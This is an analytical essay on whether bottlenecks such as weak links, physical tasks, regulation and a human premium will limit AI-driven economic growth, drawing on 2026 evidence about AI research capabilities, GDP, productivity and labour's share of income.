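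Chad Jones's essay *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, presents a similar view for a wider audience. Computers invert matrices quickly, but Jones points out that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones thinks growth might exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. The essay's Chinese edition, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), discloses that Anthropic approached Jones after the essay had reached proofs, and that Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid Anthropic employee since 30 June 2026.

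Jones adds that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even as they slow its benefits. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his example of the space shuttle Challenger, lost in 1986 when a rubber seal failed. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports a calculation by Jones and Tonetti about tasks worth 1 percent of GDP. Making those tasks ten times as productive raises output by less than 1 percent, while making them a tenth as productive initially cuts it by 68 percent. This asymmetry is another reason to doubt Ramani and Wang's inference that bottlenecks make a catastrophe unlikely.

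### The case for an explosion

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that AI workers would restore the feedback between output and labour that Davidson's 2021 report relied on. They consider nine objections, including bottlenecks, and find most unlikely to be decisive, but they don't think high confidence in explosive growth is justified. Their conclusion applies to AI that can replace human labour broadly, whereas Ramani and Wang doubt that AI will be able to do this.

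Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2025) focus on feedback between fields of research. Better chips help people develop better software, for example, and better software helps them design chips. With two fields, growth explodes if the effect of progress in each field on the other outweighs the rate at which ideas get harder to find within each. Progress in a field can therefore accelerate even if its own ideas are getting harder to find. A bottleneck in one field is also less permanent if research in another can produce the tools to remove it.

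Other critics accept Jones and Tonetti's mechanism but not their pace. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two camps differ mainly over how seriously to take weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because its author expects automation to happen sooner than Jones does. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, in the version of their paper that this forecast responds to, has growth reaching 13 percent by 2040.

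Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, and cite OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Yet they consider economic growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a baseline. Even that baseline would exceed the historical ceiling that Ramani and Wang start from.

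### If AI automates AI research

Ramani and Wang write that the most common reply to their essay was that AI could soon take over AI research, then improve itself rapidly and become intelligent enough to solve the remaining problems. They answer that automating AI research faces many of the same hurdles, and that even a highly intelligent machine couldn't automate all other research by itself. They suggest that to build an AI that solves everything else, "we may need to solve that same everything else in the first ...".

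Later evidence undercuts the part of this answer about AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluation organisation METR reports the length of task that models complete half the time, measured by how long skilled people take. In March 2025 this was about an hour on METR's largely software-based tasks. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. These models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. This progress did not require robots that can tie shoelaces, one of the unsolved problems Ramani and Wang listed.

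Even if AI can write the code for research, choosing which experiments to run could have remained a human bottleneck. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this in *TasteVal* (October 2026), using eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for a fixed coding agent to run and drew conclusions from the results. Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task, and this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. This already weakens Jones's example of people deciding which hypothesis to test.

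AI researchers still need computing power, which even a very capable AI can't create by thinking. Suppose computing power accounts for half of a laboratory's research costs. If σ is 0.3 and the supply of computing power is fixed, even unlimited thinking would raise research output by only 35 percent. But TasteVal suggests that better thinking also makes each experiment more informative, so the supply of useful experiments isn't really fixed. Its eight tasks are too few to show how far this effect will go, but they are evidence against treating computing power as a rigid limit.

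The part of Ramani and Wang's answer about research outside AI is more convincing. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI that improves its own cognitive abilities without limit while physical tasks remain essential. Output explodes only if the AI can also keep raising productivity in those tasks. They give power plants as an example of how hard that could be, since thermodynamics limits a plant's efficiency however clever the engineers are.

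Protein design is one test of how far AI can get without laboratory work. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that its general-purpose models designed new proteins using reasoning and code, work that usually requires specialised biology models. Specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, and proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets. According to UA.News, about 11 percent of the designs bound. AI did much of the design work, but OpenAI still needed laboratory tests to find out which designs worked.

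## Physical, regulatory and human bottlenecks, and how they have held up

Laboratory tests are one of many slow steps that Ramani and Wang describe in The Gradient. Some others, such as driving and building, are physical, and better machines could take them over. Others exist because of laws or because people want a person to do the work, and better machines alone don't remove those. Since 2023, the technical bottlenecks have weakened faster than the rest.

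### Robots, driverless cars and the cost of computing

People find it easy to grip a cup, but engineers have found such physical skills much harder to build into machines than chess or calculation. Ramani and Wang think growth is very unlikely to accelerate greatly until engineers solve this problem, because housing, healthcare, manufacturing and transport all involve physical work. Their essay listed tying a shoelace as one of the unsolved tasks. Google DeepMind showed a two-armed robot doing it 15 months later, in September 2024, though fixing a roof would be much harder.

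Ramani and Wang took their evidence on driverless cars from Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, who had collected 31 predictions made by industry insiders since 1960. By 2023, the dates for 27 of these had passed, and all 27 were wrong. Ramani and Wang blame the "long tail" of situations that are missing from the training data, hard to describe, or too dangerous to get wrong.

This record shows that insiders were too optimistic about dates, but it is weak evidence about whether the cars would eventually work. Some already did. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had been carrying paying passengers in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel since 2020. It opened its service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, and by April 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Those rides are still a tiny part of American driving, so the example now supports the weaker claim that physical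 technology spreads slowly even after it works.

The essay's doubts about computing power have held up less well. Ramani and Wang quoted the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, who thought it impractical to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars needed for another tenfold increase in computing, but companies have since found the money. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026), the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), writes that AI investment will probably exceed what earlier generations spent on railways, the electricity grid or the internet. The essay also cited a warning that high-quality training text might run out by 2026, but models have kept improving.

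Energy may be harder to buy. According to Georgieva, data centres will use 3 percent of the world's electricity by 2030, more than Japan uses today. AI developers therefore increasingly depend on a sector that Ramani and Wang count among the hardest to change.

### Sectors that law protects

Together with housing, transport and healthcare, that sector makes up over a third of American GDP by the essay's figure. Ramani and Wang argue that people already know how to remove many limits on growth in such sectors, but that social and political barriers stop them. They cite Comin and Mestieri, who found that much of the variation in countries' incomes in the twentieth century reflects how intensively each country used new technologies.

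Their most vivid example is the London Underground. Callum Williams of The Economist, apparently in *Your job is (probably) safe from artificial intelligence* (2023), noted that Underground drivers earned nearly twice the national median although the technology to replace them, at least partly, had existed for decades. London opened the Victoria line in 1968 with trains that drove themselves between stations, and the Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers since 1987. Underground trains still have a driver in the cab. Part of the obstacle is physical, since the old tunnels and platforms would need rebuilding, and better AI would change very little here.

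Laws can also change quickly. The essay mentions the United States' ban on commercial supersonic flight over land, which President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to repeal in June 2025. Nuclear power is less encouraging because its share of the world's energy has stagnated since the 1990s.

The Baumol effect makes this kind of bottleneck hard to forecast. As everything else gets cheaper, the protected sectors take a larger share of household budgets, which gives voters more reason to change the rules and people who earn their living in those sectors more reason to defend them. AI can also help people defend the rules. Williams pointed out that an opponent of new housing can use GPT-4 to write a 1,000-page planning objection in five minutes, which somebody then has to answer.

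### Radiologists and the human premium

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Ramani and Wang reply that job postings for radiologists reached a record in 2021. Demand has remained high. In September 2025 Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology training positions that year, and that radiologists' average pay was 48 percent higher than in 2015.

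Mousa's explanation combines several kinds of bottleneck, and better models would solve only the technical one. Models that do well on test images do worse in real hospitals. Regulators and insurers are reluctant to let software work alone. Radiologists also spend much of their time on other work, such as talking to patients and colleagues, and hospitals order more scans when reading them becomes cheaper.

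Ramani and Wang think much of the economy is social in this way. Teachers motivate students as well as passing on facts, and nurses comfort patients. If buyers value human work because it is scarce, it will command what they call a "human premium". They credit the idea to a recent article by "one of us", probably an unsigned piece in The Economist from May 2023, which a blog has reposted as *An economic thought experiment*.

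The article assumes an AI that is cheap, safe and better than people at everything, including physical work. It suggests that people might still pay for a human carer because the carer is giving up scarce time. It also mentions artificial diamonds, which have the same molecular structure as mined ones but sell for around 70 percent less. If people won't accept machine-made substitutes in enough of the economy, the Baumol effect deepens, and measured growth could fall to zero.

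Some evidence supports the premium. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* notes that interest in chess has grown since a computer beat the world champion in 1997. It also cites Fred Hirsch's 1977 argument that richer people spend more on positional goods, which are valuable because others can't have them. In the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), the economist Adam Ozimek points to jobs that employers could in theory have automated long ago.

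However, a high price for human work doesn't mean that it will take a large share of spending. If most couples buy cheaper lab-grown diamonds, mined stones become a luxury trade, like the fine pottery in Baumol's 1967 paper. The premium for human work slows growth only if people keep buying human services in large quantities as they become relatively more expensive. That seems plausible for childcare, but much less so for tax advice.

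When people choose a human carer over a capable robot, the slower growth reflects their own preference. This differs from other bottlenecks, such as planning rules that block new flats and leave people without homes they want.

### How fast an economy could grow with a third of it stuck

The next calculation is not in the essay. Suppose the four protected sectors, taken as exactly a third of the economy, never improve, while AI improves the other two thirds without limit. The ceiling formula from the two-sector model then gives these results:

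| σ | Output can rise | Growth a year if this takes 20 years | If it takes 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 times | 5.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.3 | 4.8 times | 8.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 9 times | 11.6% | 4.5% |

Growth can therefore exceed three percent a year before the economy reaches the ceiling. Even in the first row, where people refuse all substitution, growth averages more than three percent if the economy reaches the ceiling in less than 37 years. Growth then falls to the rate at which the protected third improves, which is zero in this example.

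These figures assume that workers can move into the protected sectors. If they can't, the ninefold rise at σ = 0.5 shrinks to threefold, and at σ = 0 output doesn't rise at all. Licensing rules and long training could therefore matter as much as the technology. The other two thirds of the economy also include a lot of physical and social work, so assuming that productivity there can rise "without limit" is very optimistic about AI.

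### Growth and productivity in 2026

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). This doesn't refute the essay's baseline, which concerns the trend in growth per person. Quarterly growth varies widely. It was 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2 percent in the fourth, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

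Brown attributes the upward revision in the latest growth figure to consumer spending and to business investment, driven by software and the AI build-out. A new data centre counts towards GDP when a company builds it, whether or not the AI inside ever makes anyone more productive. Georgieva describes the present boom as extra demand and expects the productivity gain later, when it could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade. That would leave output about 5 percent higher after ten years than it would otherwise be.

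Productivity is the better test, and so far its growth looks ordinary. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, but only 0.3 percent in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports an increase of 2.1 percent over the whole year, close to the long-run average of about 2 percent.

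The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, published in February 2026, tried to isolate AI's contribution to productivity growth. Surveys found that 41 percent of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, but it was involved in only 5.7 percent of working hours in mid-2025. Combining the increase in hours involving AI with the time workers save suggests that AI added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth over the year. The Economist considered even this estimate too generous because it assumes workers use all the saved time productively. In another survey, nine out of ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity.

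The data fit the slow adoption predicted in the essay, but they can't show whether a bottleneck is permanent or adoption is only delayed. These surveys covered older models, and factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors.

Or GDP may be the wrong measure of AI's effects. Khanna (2026), in *Now you see it, now you don't*, reports the Nobel laureate Michael Spence's view that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics. GDP counts what people pay for. If a tenant gets good legal advice from a free chatbot instead of a lawyer, the tenant is better off but GDP falls by the lawyer's fee. Conversely, if two neighbours use AI to prolong a dispute and their lawyers charge for the extra work, GDP rises though neither neighbour is better off.

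As with Jones's example of cheap corn, such gaps limit what we can infer about AI's importance from slow growth, but they don't weaken the claim about growth itself.

### Why is workers' share of income falling?

Pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of American gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. A separate official measure also fell, from 63.9 percent in early 2000 to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since 1947, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026).

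This seems to be the opposite of what the Baumol effect predicts. If human work is the slow and essential part of the economy, the people who do it should receive a growing share of income, just as construction's share of spending rises from 50 to 91 percent in the two-sector example with σ at 0.5.

But the Baumol effect concerns shifts between industries, and the recent fall in the labour share has happened within them. Richard Audoly, an economist at the New York Fed, told S&P Global (2026) that the share seems to be falling across all industries. Spending can move towards hospitals and schools while workers in every industry receive a smaller part of what their employers earn.

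Sunil (2026), in *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low*, lists automation, globalisation and weaker unions as possible causes of the fall in labour's share. S&P Global adds that prices have risen faster than wages. Jared Bernstein, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, finds it unusual that the share fell while unemployment was low, since workers can normally bargain for more then. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Labor Share Fell. So What?*, suggests that part of the fall may not be real, because statisticians may count some business owners' earnings from their own work as income from capital.

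The think tank ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers Declining Share of Income* (2026) objects that companies kept most of their extra profits for reinvestment. But how companies used their profits doesn't explain why workers received a smaller share of income.

AI probably explains little of the decline in the labor share to date. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the New York Fed, describes drops in the 2000s and another sharp one after the pandemic. The economist Gregory Daco, cited in Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026), says the productivity gains so far also predate AI.

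But if the share keeps falling as AI spreads, that will be evidence against the human premium and the idea that people are the main bottleneck. It wouldn't rule out other bottlenecks, because when chips, electricity or land are scarce, the income goes to their owners and counts as capital income. Aghion and colleagues' model allows for this, since fast automation can make machines the scarce input.

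### Ramani's views in 2025

In January 2025 Ramani discussed AI and growth with the writer Jasmine Sun, who published the transcript as *builders vs. prigs (ft. arjun ramani)*. He criticised the "progress" movement, a loose coalition that wants faster innovation, for paying too little attention to diffusion, the spread of existing technology. He said Britain is at the frontier of biotech and AI, but diffusion is poor outside London. He proposed education and competition between firms as remedies. He wasn't speaking about AI in particular, but his point fits the essay's argument that inventing a technology is only part of the work. According to the Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships, he had learned while reporting in India how social and institutional barriers hold back adoption.

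He also told Sun that "we've learned that the fast takeoff scenarios are not likely to happen". In a fast takeoff, AI would improve from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a very short time. "Learned" was too strong, because although the economic data of 2026 show no takeoff, AI has since become much better at AI research, where a takeoff would probably begin.

Ramani's research question at the time was how to model AI that is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. He preferred this assumption to one in which AI matches people exactly at no cost. If AI can read a thousand contracts an hour but can't wire a house, electricians keep their advantage, and they and AI users gain from trading with each other. The same unevenness holds back growth in the 2023 essay. The two views are consistent because scarce work limits output and whoever does it is paid well.

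He then said that growth is highest when AI does well at what people do badly, because such AI creates new tasks and industries. This is harder to reconcile with the essay's main argument. The essay does include a version of the point in a footnote, borrowed from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson: if the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, they would still have been far poorer than people are today. But the main text is mostly about how many existing human tasks AI can take over. If new kinds of work matter more, that number is a poor guide to growth, and an AI that leaves many existing jobs to people could still raise output a great deal.

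New products weaken the bottleneck argument only when they replace something the slow sectors provide. A vaccine that prevents a disease saves years of hospital care, but a new kind of video game leaves people needing just as many houses as before. If new products reduced the protected sectors from a third of the economy to a quarter, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would rise from 9 times to 16 times the original output.
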